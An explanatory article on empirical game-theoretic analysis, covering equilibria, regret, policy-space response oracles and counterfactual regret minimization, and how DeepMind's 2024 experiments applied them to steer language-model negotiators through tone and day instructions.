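# Empirical game-theoretic analysis with natural-language strategies generated by language models

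## Games, strategies and equilibria estimated from simulation

Empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA) is a method for studying strategic behaviour in situations too complicated to write down as a mathematical model. An analyst picks a handful of strategies, simulates them against each other many times, enters the average results in a table, and solves the table as a small game. Computer scientists developed the method in the early 2000s for auctions and trading markets. More recently, researchers have applied it to conversations between language models. In this setting, a strategy may be a piece of text, such as an instruction to write in an assertive tone, and the result is how well each side did in a negotiation, a debate or a scam call.

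The terms come from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's gain depends on what the others do. One invented example can introduce nearly all of them.

### Two negotiators

A game has *players*, and each player has a set of *strategies*. A strategy specifies what the player will do in every situation that can arise. In haggling, "demand 60% and walk away from anything lower" is a strategy, but "demand 60%" alone is not, because it leaves open what the player does after a refusal. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player.

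Suppose that two negotiators are dividing a contract, and that each can be firm or soft. Two firm negotiators reach no deal and get 0 each. When one is firm and the other soft, the firm one gets 6 and the soft one 2. Two soft negotiators get 4 each. Since the two are in identical positions, one player's payoffs are enough to describe the game:

| Own strategy | Other is firm | Other is soft |
|---|---|---|
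| Firm | 0 | 6 |
| Soft | 2 | 4 |

A *best response* is the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent. The best response to a firm negotiator is to be soft, which earns 2 instead of 0, and the best response to a soft negotiator is to be firm, which earns 6 instead of 4.

A player can also randomise by using a *mixed strategy*, which is a probability distribution over strategies. Its payoff is the average payoff over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the opponent is firm with probability $p$, being firm earns $6(1-p)$ on average, and being soft earns $2p + 4(1-p) = 4 - 2p$.

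A *Nash equilibrium* is a choice of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the equilibrium where both negotiators use the same mixed strategy, firm and soft must earn the same, because otherwise a player would do better by dropping the worse one. Setting $6 - 6p = 4 - 2p$ gives $p = 1/2$, so each negotiator is firm half the time and earns 3.

Both players would do better if both were soft, since each would get 4. But that outcome is not stable, because either could switch to firm and get 6. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and the result can still be poor for everyone.

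This game also has two lopsided equilibria, in which one negotiator is always firm and the other always soft. The firm one would drop from 6 to 4 by softening, and the soft one would drop from 2 to 0 by hardening, so neither gains by switching. The definition of equilibrium doesn't select among the three equilibria, and if each negotiator plays its part in the lopsided one it prefers, both are firm and both get nothing. This problem doesn't arise in two-player *zero-sum* games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, because multiple solutions are interchangeable, as Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*. Most negotiations are not zero-sum, so it matters which equilibrium a *solver* (an algorithm that computes an equilibrium of a given game) returns.

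### Regret, and a weaker kind of equilibrium

Real computations rarely land exactly on an equilibrium, and analysts need a measure of how far off they are. *Regret* is the amount a player loses by using its strategy instead of the best response. When both negotiators are soft, each earns 4 and could have had 6, so each has a regret of 2. *NashConv* adds up the regrets of all players, which here makes 4:

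$$\text{NashConv}(\sigma) = \sum_i \Big[ \max_{s_i'} u_i(s_i', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma) \Big]$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ stands for the strategies of all players, $\sigma_{-i}$ for those of everyone except player $i$, and $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff. NashConv is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

Some papers report the largest single regret, 2 in the example, instead of the sum. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the maximum as the more standard choice in game theory. For natural-language strategies, a more important complication is that the formula requires the best response, which nobody can compute exactly in a large game. An analyst who substitutes the best alternative found so far gets a lower bound, and the true regret may be much higher.

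Some solvers look for a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, which is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium. It is a joint distribution of play, in which the players' choices can depend on each other, such that no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed strategy while the others keep following the distribution. For example, if the two negotiators let a coin decide who is firm and who is soft, each averages 4, compared with 3 in the mixed equilibrium. A negotiator who instead commits to always being firm, or always being soft, averages 3, because the opponent still follows the coin and is firm half the time. Neither negotiator gains by committing, so the coin produces a coarse correlated equilibrium.

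*Correlated optimin* (2026) defines a *correlated equilibrium* as one in which no player gains by deviating, even after seeing its own recommendation. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no player gains by committing to a deviation before seeing its recommendation. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one.

The weaker notion matters because many solvers converge to it. These solvers have each player adjust its play over many rounds to reduce its regret, and then average the rounds. Gemp and colleagues note that when all players do this, the average converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium. Convergence to a Nash equilibrium is guaranteed only in certain classes of games, mainly two-player zero-sum games.

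### From conversation to payoff table

The negotiation example needed only four numbers, but a real conversation can't be described so compactly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, a 50-piece message can take about $10^{235}$ forms, and a strategy must specify a reply to every possible history of messages. The well-known successes of game-solving programs came in card, board and video games, where players have far fewer choices at each turn. Payoffs can also be hard to define. Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues (2024), in *States as Strings as Strategies*, observe that a business negotiation may map to money, while a chat at the office water cooler has no obvious score.

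In EGTA, the analyst gets around the first difficulty by listing only a few strategies instead of all of them. The analyst simulates every combination of these strategies and estimates each payoff as the average over repeated runs. The resulting table is an *empirical game*, which any ordinary solver can work on. The players in the simulation may act over many turns and react to what they observe, but the table represents each strategy as a single row.

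In *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) write that the earliest game of this kind that they could find is in William Walsh's 2001 doctoral dissertation, which estimated payoffs for bidding strategies in supply-chain formation. Walsh and a group at IBM then studied pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three rule-of-thumb strategies. Michael Wellman's group at the University of Michigan developed the approach systematically over the following two decades. Much of its early material came from the Trading Agent Competition, a series of market games for which research teams submitted trading programs. Because the programs were designed independently, researchers had to analyse afterwards how they interacted. One such study helped explain why the 2003 supply-chain tournament was prone to ruinous price cutting.

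In a small auction from the survey, three bidders compete for three goods sold one after another, and the winner of each pays its own bid. Every bidder offers a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of what the next good would add to the value of its holdings. That makes 27 combinations, but only ten are distinct because the bidders are interchangeable. Each of the ten was simulated 10,000 times to produce a table of average payoffs. When all three bidders use 0.3, each earns 51.5 on average. A bidder who alone switches to 0.5 earns 44.2, and one who alone switches to 0.7 earns 28.9. Everyone using 0.3 is therefore an equilibrium, and it is the only one in the table.

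The simulations support the claim that 0.3 is stable against 0.5 and 0.7. It is also stable against 0.4, though by a slim margin: a bidder at 0.4 earned 50.5 against two bidders at 0.3. The table has no row for 0.2 or for a bidder who looks ahead to later auctions, so the results don't establish that rational bidders would bid 0.3. An equilibrium of an empirical game is an equilibrium only relative to the listed strategies, and this is true of every result in the field, including those about language models.

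Wellman and colleagues name two other ways the table can differ from the situation it models. The simulator is only an approximation, and the averages have sampling error, which shifts the solution. Suppose the simulations put the firm negotiator's payoff against a soft one at 7 when it is really 6. The solver would then recommend being firm 60% of the time instead of 50%. The harm is small, since a player in the true game could gain only 0.24 by deviating from that recommendation.

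### Growing the list

If the weak point is the list of strategies, the natural remedy is to extend it, and to do so where the current solution is vulnerable. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) is the standard procedure. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it in this form:

1. Start with a short list of strategies for each player. Lanctot and colleagues began with a single one that acts at random.
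2. Simulate every combination that is not yet in the payoff table, and enter the average payoffs.
3. Solve the table, which gives a mixed strategy for each player.
4. For each player, hold the opponents fixed at that solution and search for a new strategy that earns as much as possible against them. The component that does the searching is the *oracle*.
5. Add the new strategies to the list and return to step 2. Stop when the estimated regret falls below a threshold, or when the budget runs out.

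Take the negotiators through one round. The list holds firm and soft, and the solver has returned the symmetric equilibrium, half firm and half soft, in which each player earns 3. Now suppose the oracle proposes a *conditional* strategy, which opens softly and hardens only if the other side does. Simulation shows that it earns 3 against firm, 5 against soft and 4 against itself, while firm and soft each earn 3 against it. Against the current mixture it earns $\tfrac12 \cdot 3 + \tfrac12 \cdot 5 = 4$. That beats 3, so it enters the table:

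| Own strategy | Other is firm | Other is soft | Other is conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Soft | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Conditional | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Conditional earns more than soft in every column, so a player maximizing payoff would never choose soft. With soft eliminated, conditional also earns more than firm in both remaining columns. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore conditional against conditional, with a payoff of 4 for each player.

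All three of the earlier Nash equilibria are gone. In the new table, each player could gain 1 by switching from the half-and-half mixture to conditional, so the mixture's NashConv has risen from 0 to 2. Wellman and colleagues note that the regret of a given mixture never falls as the list of strategies grows, because each added strategy is another possible deviation. For the same reason, low regret against a short list is weak evidence of stability. A fourth strategy that earned more than 4 against conditional would undo the new equilibrium too.

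The coin flip, however, is not a correlated equilibrium of the larger game. A negotiator assigned to be soft knows that the other will be firm, and would get 3 instead of 2 by switching to conditional. The coin flip is still a coarse correlated equilibrium, because a negotiator who had to commit to conditional before the toss would average 4, no more than by following the coin. A solver that guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium can therefore recommend being soft half the time, even when another strategy on the list is better against every opponent.

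### What the oracle responds to

PSRO generalises the *double oracle* method of 2003, which extends a list of strategies by adding exact best responses to the list's current Nash equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues (2017) replaced the exact best response with an approximate one found by deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error to earn reward. They also left open which mixture of opponents the oracle, the method that finds the response, should train against. Other methods can serve as the oracle. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the new strategy as a program.

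That choice has large effects. In rock-paper-scissors, an oracle that responds only to the opponent's most recent strategy cycles forever from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. If it responds instead to the equilibrium of all the listed strategies, the list soon contains all three moves, and the solver returns the even mixture. But Nash equilibrium is not always the best target. An equilibrium may put all its weight on a few strategies, and a new strategy trained only against those can do badly against the rest. Lanctot and colleagues therefore proposed a solver that plays every listed strategy with at least some minimum probability.

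Their solver modifies *replicator dynamics*, an idea from evolutionary biology that treats a mixed strategy as a population of strategies. A strategy's share of the population grows when its payoff is above the population average and shrinks when it is below. In the original firm-or-soft game, the share $p$ of firm players changes at the rate $p(1-p)(2-4p)$, so from any mixed starting point it moves towards one half, the equilibrium found above. In other games the shares may cycle without settling.

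Adding strategies to the list also does not guarantee steady progress. Wellman and colleagues give a game with four strategies in which adding them in numerical order produces solutions with regrets of 3, 4, 5 and 0, so the solutions get worse until the last strategy is added. An oracle that found best responses would have avoided this by adding the fourth strategy second, since it is the best response to the first.

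If a game has finitely many strategies and the oracle always has some chance of finding an improvement when one exists, PSRO with a Nash solver eventually reaches a Nash equilibrium of the full game, though Bighashdel and colleagues caution that the list may have to include every strategy first. A conversation with a cap on message length is also finite, but with $10^{235}$ possible messages this guarantee is of no practical use. Gemp and colleagues acknowledge that their own PSRO loop for dialogue runs for a limited number of oracle steps and cannot cover the space of language. When a search stops because it has run out of resources, Bighashdel and colleagues call the result a *resource-bounded* Nash equilibrium, meaning that the available effort turned up no profitable deviation. The strength of that result depends on how hard and how well the oracle searched.

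## Turning a dialogue into a game tree: the 2024 DeepMind experiments

A payoff table records how whole conversations turned out, but not how a speaker should answer a particular offer or refusal. To work out what to do at each turn, game theorists use the *extensive form*, which represents a game as a tree. Each node is a point where someone has to move, each branch is a possible move, and each leaf is a finished game with a payoff for every player.

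In February 2024, Gemp and colleagues at Google DeepMind described how they built game trees from conversations between language models and ran an ordinary solver on them. The later version, *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, added measurements of how much players gain from the solver's advice in fruit trading and extended the scheduling test to more games.

### Instructions as moves

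Conversations involve chance and hidden information, and the extensive form can represent both. In Kuhn poker, for example, a teaching game with three cards (Jack, Queen and King), two players each receive a random card and then bet or pass. A player holding the Queen doesn't know whether the opponent has the Jack or the King, so two nodes of the tree look the same to that player. A group of nodes that a player cannot tell apart is an *information state*, and a strategy must prescribe the same behaviour at every node in it.

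Gemp and colleagues match the parts of a tree to the parts of a dialogue as follows:

| Game tree | Dialogue |
|---|---|
| Player | A prompted language model |
| Action | The choice of an instruction, such as "use a calm tone" |
| Chance move | The draw of a random seed for the model |
| Transition to the next node | The model writes a message |
| History | All instructions and seeds so far |
| Information state | The messages so far, the player's own past instructions and its private information |
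| End of the game | A cap on messages, or a model's verdict that the conversation is over |
| Payoff | A number that another prompted model assigns after reading the dialogue |

A language model usually gives different replies to the same prompt because it uses a random number generator. If the generator's seed is fixed, the same prompt always produces the same text. The tree can therefore treat the choice of seed as a chance move that picks one of a few seeds with equal probability, and the prompt and seed together determine the message. This keeps the tree finite, but a few samples have to represent everything the model might have written.

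The DeepMind team used instructions to the language model as the game's actions. If the solver had chosen the words themselves, it would have had to search for the best possible text at every information state, and the model's ability to write fluent messages would have gone unused.

Gemp and colleagues also considered having players choose the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but they give two reasons against this. First, weights vary continuously, and games with continuous strategies may have no equilibrium. Even in two-player zero-sum games, deciding whether an approximate local equilibrium exists can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Second, nobody can read a strategy from a list of weights, whereas "assertive 60% of the time" is easy to understand.

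Instructions avoid both problems because the list is short and in plain English. Meta's 2022 program for the board game Diplomacy similarly conditioned its messages on "intents". A strategy in the DeepMind trees assigns a probability to each instruction at every information state, so the solver chooses among the instructions and the language model writes the messages.

### One fruit trade through the tree

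In the scheduling game, each player has a private list of days it can meet and a private value for each day of the week. The instruction specifies which day to propose. If the players agree on a day, each receives its own value for that day. Otherwise, both receive zero.

In the fruit game, each player has a basket of fruit and private values for apples, bananas, blueberries and kiwis. A player's payoff is the change in the value of their basket. The instructions specify a tone: "calm", "assertive", "submissive" or "any". In one sample prompt, Bob has an apple and two bananas, values an apple at 10 and a banana at 5, and must write to Suzy in a calm tone. The language model, not the solver, determines what he offers her.

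Gemp and colleagues print a conversation between two players, David and Yair. David offers two blueberries and a kiwi for a banana. Yair replies that he would give his apple, or two bananas, for three kiwis. David says he would be happy to trade three kiwis for the apple and asks whether that works.

Suppose that David's strategy drew "calm" and that chance drew the first of two seeds. Those two moves lead to the tree node that contains his opening message. The other seed or another tone would have led to a different part of the tree and probably a different message. Yair sees the message but not the tone instruction or David's values. If "calm" and "assertive" produced the same words, he couldn't distinguish the two branches, and his strategy would have to treat them alike. Yair then draws a tone, chance draws a seed, and these produce his counter-offer.

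If the cap on messages ends the game at David's question, there is no deal and both players should get zero. Suppose instead that Yair accepts and trades an apple for three of David's kiwis. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that David values a kiwi at 1 and an apple at 6, and Yair values a kiwi at 4 and an apple at 5. David gains $6 - 3 = 3$ and Yair gains $12 - 5 = 7$, and the leaf stores that pair of numbers.

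Nothing in the tree enforces the rules of trading. In the printed dialogue, Yair mentions having one banana and then offers two. The language model can generate such an offer because, unlike a chess program, it isn't restricted to legal moves. The model that assigns payoffs then has to score a dialogue containing an offer that can't be fulfilled.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

The solver was *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and three co-authors published in 2007 for games with hidden information. CFR repeatedly plays the game against itself. After each round, it shifts probability at every information state towards the actions that would have earned more.

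The rule for shifting probability is *regret matching*. Suppose that Yair has just read David's opening message and, leaving out "any", has three tones to choose from. He starts by using each with probability 1/3. Given how David currently plays, an assertive tone would earn 6 on average, a calm one 5 and a submissive one 1, so the even mixture earns 4. The regret for each tone is its average payoff minus the mixture's, which gives 2 for assertive, 1 for calm and −3 for submissive.

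Regret matching sets negative regrets to zero, then gives each action a probability proportional to its regret. Yair's regrets of 2, 1 and 0 sum to 3, so the new probabilities are 2/3 for assertive, 1/3 for calm and 0 for submissive.

David has adjusted his strategy in the meantime. Suppose the three tones would now earn 2, 5 and 4 against it. Yair's mixture earns $\tfrac23 \cdot 2 + \tfrac13 \cdot 5 = 3$, so this round's regrets are −1, 2 and 1. Adding these to the earlier regrets gives running totals of 1, 3 and −2. In the third round, Yair is assertive with probability 1/4 and calm with probability 3/4.

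CFR does this at every information state at once:

1. Start with equal probabilities for all actions at every information state.
2. Go through the tree and work out what each action would earn if the player chose it there and followed its current strategy afterwards.
3. Subtract what the current mixture earns there. Multiply the difference by the probability that chance and the other player's moves lead to this information state, and add the result to the action's running total.
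4. Use regret matching on the running totals to set new probabilities.
5. Return to step 2. After the last round, output the average of the strategies used, not the final one.

The name comes from step 3, where the weight leaves out the player's own probability of reaching the information state, as if the player had been trying to get there. A situation that the opponent rarely allows therefore has little influence on the totals.

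The average in step 5 can differ a lot from the latest strategy. Over his first two rounds, Yair was on average assertive half the time, calm a third and submissive a sixth. For later moves, the average gives more weight to rounds in which the player was more likely to reach that point. The strategy may keep swinging from round to round while the average settles. Because neither of these games is zero-sum, the average is only sure to approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, and its distance from a Nash equilibrium has to be measured.

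### Gains over the unguided model

A single trade would be weak evidence, so the DeepMind team generated games automatically. Its code, *chat_games*, describes a game almost entirely in text: a prompt template, a list of instructions, questions for the model that assigns payoffs, and a few sample names, baskets and values. A language model generates more names, baskets and values in the same style, and the code combines them into new games. In the published example, the model generates ten names and three of each kind of private information. All players must share the same list of instructions, so the code cannot, for example, create a game in which the seller and buyer have different sets of tactics.

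The code is part of OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games and solvers. *open_spiel Documentation* (2026) describes every game as a tree of states in which an explicit chance player handles the randomness. Because *chat_games* puts dialogues into that format, the team could run the library's existing CFR solver on them, as one would on poker.

The later version of the paper reports two averages over 200 generated games:

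| Game | CFR gain | NashConv |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting scheduling | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Fruit trading | 0.038 | 0.009 |

In the baseline, both players receive the instruction "any" at every turn. *CFR gain* measures how much one player would gain by switching to the CFR strategy while the other stays with "any". NashConv measures how much the players could gain by abandoning the CFR strategy when both start with it. In both games, CFR gain is about four times NashConv.

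The table doesn't give the payoff scale, so the absolute sizes are hard to judge. The February version gave a range of 0 to 20 for 67 scheduling games. In those games, CFR gain was 1.596 and NashConv was 0.417, or about 8% and 2% of the range. The ratio was again close to four.

NashConv measures only deviations within the tree. In fruit trading, a value of 0.009 means that no way of choosing among "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any" does much better against the CFR strategy. The calculation doesn't cover a player who bluffs about the contents of its basket or refuses every trade below some ratio, because neither instruction is among those four options.

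Gemp and colleagues conclude from the two measures together that the CFR strategy is approximately an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, meaning one that a population can adopt without a small group of newcomers displacing it. If an alternative does equally well against a stable strategy, the stable strategy must earn more against the alternative than the alternative earns against itself. CFR gain checks this for only one alternative, the player who always uses "any", so the evidence is narrower than the conclusion.

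The team wanted to compare the solver with a language model that had no guidance, but because of limitations in the code, they told the model to use "any" tone instead. The February version states that this instruction was intended to make the model perform much like one told nothing, but does not test whether it does.

Another difficulty is that the solver is scored on the same tree it uses to choose its branches, so some of its gain may be luck. Suppose that tone had no effect, and that every final message was equally likely to lead to a payoff of 0 or 1. With two seeds per tone, as in the published example, a player who could see the tree and pick the best of the four tones would average 0.84, while "any" would average 0.5. The gain would vanish as soon as the model wrote new messages. The reported gains are far smaller than in this extreme case, but a positive CFR gain could still come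 from either a useful tone or a lucky sample.

### When messages don't match their instructions

The team also checked whether the instructions had the intended effect. A language model read each message and guessed which instruction had produced it. In fruit trading, it named the right tone for 43% of 843 messages, where random guessing among three tones would score 33%. In scheduling, it named the right day for 26% of 2,148 messages, compared with 14% for random guessing.

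The averages combine very different results for individual tones and days. The model recovered "calm" 69% of the time and "assertive" 58%, but "submissive" only 17%, which is worse than guessing. It recovered Monday 53% of the time, but Saturday only 12% and Sunday 16%. Gemp and colleagues suspect that weekend meetings were rare in the training data.

An unclear tone isn't necessarily the writer's fault, since a polite email about kiwis could also read as calm or submissive. The February version notes that some instructions may naturally lead to the same message. A day of the week is less ambiguous, and the paper's examples of failures show the writer not following its instructions. When told to propose Saturday, it wrote that it was unavailable on Saturday and needed to meet on Friday. When told to propose Wednesday, it replied that it would be out of the office that day.

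Those replies might be sensible. Every day is a permitted action at every node, including days when the player is away, so an instruction can contradict the private calendar in the same prompt. In some of the failures, the model may have followed the calendar instead of the instruction.

The solver's arithmetic is still valid despite the low recovery rates, because the payoff on a branch labelled "submissive" is the payoff of whatever the model wrote after receiving that instruction. If the instruction leads to better trades, a player should use it, even if the resulting messages aren't submissive. But the result is then about how that model responds to that instruction. It doesn't show that submissive negotiators do well, or that the same advice would help a person.

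Gemp and colleagues regard this as a fault of the language model and expect a model that follows instructions better to fix it. Such a model would probably make the labels more accurate, but it would also write different messages and respond differently to its opponent's, which would change the payoffs. An equilibrium over instructions is specific to the model that produced the tree, so the solver would have to compute it again.

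### Teaching a small network to imitate the solver

Building and solving a new tree before every conversation would take too much computation for regular use, so the team trained a small neural network to predict the solver's output. They generated 200 games and ran CFR on each for ten rounds. With so few rounds, the equal probabilities used in the first round still make up a tenth of the average strategy at a player's first move.

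For every information state, the team saved the solver's probabilities together with an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that represents the text. The embeddings came from T5, an older Google language model. The team then trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units to predict the probabilities from the embedding. In a new conversation, the network takes the embedding of the dialogue so far and outputs a probability for each instruction. The program draws one instruction according to these probabilities and adds it to the language model's prompt.

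The team tested this imitation model on games outside the training set in a *meta-game*, where each of two players picks an agent, either the imitation model or the baseline, to negotiate on its behalf. At the approximate equilibrium, players chose the imitation model about 76% of the time in fruit trading but only about 44% in scheduling.

These percentages are equilibrium shares, not win rates or payoffs. A small advantage in payoff can produce a large share, and the paper doesn't report the payoffs behind the shares. If the imitation model had earned more than the baseline against both possible opponents, an exact equilibrium would have selected it every time. A share of 76% therefore means either that the baseline did at least as well against one of those opponents, or that the solver stopped before its average had settled.

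Still, the fruit result is the better evidence that the solver's advice has some value in new conversations. The names, baskets and messages were unfamiliar to the network, so lucky samples in the training trees couldn't help it directly. In scheduling, the gain within the trees did not carry over to new dialogues. Gemp and colleagues suggest that T5 embeddings capture a lot about a dialogue's tone but little about which day would be best. Part of the original gain may also have been sampling luck, or the network may not be able to do much with day instructions that the writer often doesn't follow. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

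### Since PaLM 2

These experiments used two sizes of PaLM 2, which Google introduced in 2023. There appears to be no published replication with models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models may follow an instructed tone or day more faithfully, which would give the solver more control, but they may also negotiate better without help, which would leave less room for the solver to improve their play.

*From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025) cites the DeepMind paper and addresses how to turn a description in words into a game tree. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), a study of language models as negotiators, reports in its review of earlier research that explicit game-theoretic scaffolding can make the models' behaviour more rational.

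*Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes the most closely related system, an entry in a competition that scores agents on bargaining, negotiation and persuasion against a shared pool of human and AI opponents. Its solver computes the numbers and its language model writes the accompanying message, whereas in the DeepMind fruit game the solver picks the tone and the language model picks the terms. In negotiation, the solver uses a formula to concede gradually over time. Each time the opponent rejects an offer, the solver revises its estimate of the worst price the opponent would accept.

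The solvers were fairly easy to build. The main difficulty was opponents whose behaviour violated the solvers' assumptions, so equilibrium-based strategies sometimes failed. The DeepMind tests could not have exposed this problem, because every opponent was a PaLM 2 model given instructions from the same short list.

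## Letting a language model write new strategies

In the dialogue trees, the solver could choose only from tones or days that the DeepMind team had entered. Gemp and colleagues then used PSRO, which adds new strategies to the list as it runs. Its oracle usually trains a neural network, but when strategies are short texts, an analyst can instead ask a language model for suggestions and test them in simulated conversations. Gemp and colleagues call this version *prompt-space response oracles*.

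Having a language model write new strategies avoids training, and people can read each new strategy. But it also limits what a strategy can do, because each row of the payoff table stands for a single instruction, whereas the tree solver could pick a different tone at every turn.

### Four ways to ask for a better instruction

The February 2024 version of the paper gives pseudocode for four oracles. To compare them, suppose a player earns 3.0 on average at the current equilibrium of some trading game.

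The *shotgun* oracle asks the model for $k$ instructions that are not yet on the list, plays each against the opponent's current mixture, and returns the one with the highest score. If the model suggests "stern", "playful" and "apologetic", and these score 2.8, 3.4 and 3.6, "apologetic" joins the list.

The *better-response* oracle tests suggestions one at a time and stops at the first improvement. Here it would stop at "playful" without trying "apologetic". Gemp and colleagues warn that this could be slow. If no better instruction exists, the oracle runs forever unless the scores are noisy, in which case some suggestion will eventually pass by luck.

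Unlike the previous two methods, the *trajectory-aware* oracle tells the model what has worked so far. Its prompt lists the existing instructions from lowest score to highest and asks for $k$ more that continue the upward trend. A model that sees "submissive" at 2.1, "calm" at 2.6 and "assertive" at 3.0 might guess that more forceful instructions score higher and suggest one more forceful than "assertive". Two papers from 2023 had already used similar searches to improve prompts for single models.

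The *categorical* oracle looks for new kinds of instruction. Given "tone" and "style", the model might propose "diction" as another category and list several dictions to try. The oracle keeps the category with the highest average score, which is an odd test for a best response because a player could use just the best instruction in a category. A category whose three instructions score 9, 2 and 1 averages 4, so it loses to one whose instructions all score 5.

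Gemp and colleagues tested only the shotgun oracle and left the other three to future research. Their experiments therefore don't show whether a model searches better when it can see past scores, or whether it can find useful categories that the analyst overlooked.

### The fruit-trading run

The fruit-trading run began with "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any". At each step, the team used replicator dynamics to approximate a coarse correlated equilibrium.

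"Submissive" had the largest share at the start. The oracle then added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic", in that order. By the end, most of the weight was on "assertive", "angry" and "enthusiastic". "Relaxed" had been the best candidate in its round but was not among the main tones of the final mixture. This can happen because each new strategy is chosen to beat the current mixture, which may later change.

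Gemp and colleagues suggest that "submissive" did well at first because it appealed to the other model's sense of fairness, which that model could have picked up from human text. But in one message that the team prints as a successful example of a submissive tone, the model asks for three apples in return for one banana and signs off "Your humble servant". This is a demanding offer in polite language. The instruction rarely produced a recognisably submissive message, so the label's early success is weak evidence that giving way works.

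The final mixture is advice to haggle angrily only for a player who wants an equilibrium. Another standard solution concept gives "calm" on the same payoff table.

### The Nash bargaining solution

An equilibrium is a prediction about players who choose separately. In 1950, John Nash studied a different problem: which outcome should two people agree on if they can make a binding deal? His answer, the *Nash bargaining solution*, needs one extra piece of information, the payoff $d_i$ that each player gets if they fail to agree. It picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over that fallback:

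$$\max_x \; \big(u_1(x) - d_1\big)\big(u_2(x) - d_2\big)$$

Here $x$ is a joint probability distribution over the players' strategies, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the average payoffs it produces. Nash proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- *Efficiency*: no other available outcome gives one player more without giving the other less.
- *Symmetry*: players in identical positions get the same.
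- *Scale invariance*: the choice stays the same if one player's payoffs are measured in different units.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing an option that the rule didn't choose has no effect on its choice.

These conditions can all hold even if a player would gain by deviating. In the earlier firm-or-soft game, with a fallback of 0, two soft negotiators get 4 each, for a product of 16. One firm and one soft negotiator get 6 and 2, for a product of 12. In the mixed equilibrium each earns 3, for a product of 9. The bargaining solution therefore gives each player 4 when both are soft, even though either could then get 6 by turning firm.

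Something similar may have happened in the fruit game. Gemp and colleagues remark that both players might do better if they stayed calm, but a calm trader has no guarantee against an angry one. A company that supplies the assistants on both sides of a market might reasonably steer them towards "calm", while a person who sends an assistant to haggle with strangers has more reason to want the equilibrium. The payoff table doesn't show which of them is right, so the assistants' tone depends on the choice of solution concept.

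Unguided models may already lean towards cooperation. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that when prompts covered several rounds of a non-zero-sum game, models played to maximise the players' total payoff, and fairness was central to their written reasoning. Steering such models towards an equilibrium could make them more competitive.

The fallback is one of two details that weaken the fruit comparison. Gemp and colleagues set it to the lowest payoff the game allows, minus 0.001. In scheduling, the lowest payoff is 0, which is also what the players get when they fail to agree. In fruit trading, the lowest payoff is below what a player gets by not trading, because a player can lose from a trade. In one printed dialogue, Elroy loses 3 by trading a banana he values at 5 for two kiwis he values at 1 each.

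For example, suppose the lowest possible payoff is −10 and two trades are available. In the first, each player gains 4. In the second, one player loses 1 and the other gains 12. With the true fallback of 0, the bargaining solution would never choose the second trade, because it leaves one player worse off. With a fallback of −10, the first trade scores $14 \times 14 = 196$ and the second scores $9 \times 22 = 198$, so the solution would choose the second. "Calm" might still be the solution with a fallback of 0, but the team didn't report that calculation.

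The team computed the bargaining solution from the tables of the same run, in which the oracle picked each new tone because it did well against the equilibrium. The oracle did not search for tones that would help two cooperating traders, and "calm" had been on the list of tones from the start. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead puts the bargaining solution inside PSRO, so that each new strategy trains against opponents drawn from that solution. Its agents bargain over books, hats and basketballs by exchanging proposed splits rather than sentences. In trials with people, the best agents reached about the same total payoff and bargaining score as people did with each other.

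### The scheduling run

For meeting scheduling, the team used tones as the instructions and let the language model choose which day to propose. "Submissive" again started with the largest share. The February version reports that the oracle added "angry", "happy" and "sad". The later version reports that "assertive" and "happy" dominated at the end.

The two versions also differ on how closely the bargaining solution matches the equilibrium in this game. The earlier one reports rough agreement, while the later one reports it only for the last step. They may describe different runs, because the February experiments all used the smaller PaLM 2 model, and the team later switched to the larger one after finding that it scored payoffs more accurately.

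Whether the equilibrium and the bargaining solution conflict depends on which strategies the game includes, so agreement between them is not surprising in itself. Adding the conditional strategy to the firm-or-soft game produced a new equilibrium in which each player receives 4, the same payoff as in the bargaining solution.

### What a finished search has shown

In the pseudocode, the loop ends when the instruction the oracle returns for each player is already on the list. The shotgun oracle can't meet this condition as written, because it returns the best of its new candidates even if all of them are worse than the current mixture. The rule makes sense only if the oracle also compares the new candidates with existing instructions, so that the loop stops when none of the $k$ candidates beats the best instruction already listed.

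How much that proves depends on $k$. Suppose one in twenty of the model's suggestions would be an improvement. Ten independent suggestions would then include no improvement 60% of the time. Ten failures in a row are good evidence only that improvements make up less than about a quarter of what the model tends to suggest, and they are no evidence about instructions the model would never suggest.

The loop can also stop at a mixture that a strategy on the list would beat. A coarse correlated equilibrium can include a strategy that does worse than another listed one against every opponent, as with the coin flip in the firm-or-soft game. If the oracle returned the better strategy, the loop would end with the mixture unchanged, because that strategy is already on the list.

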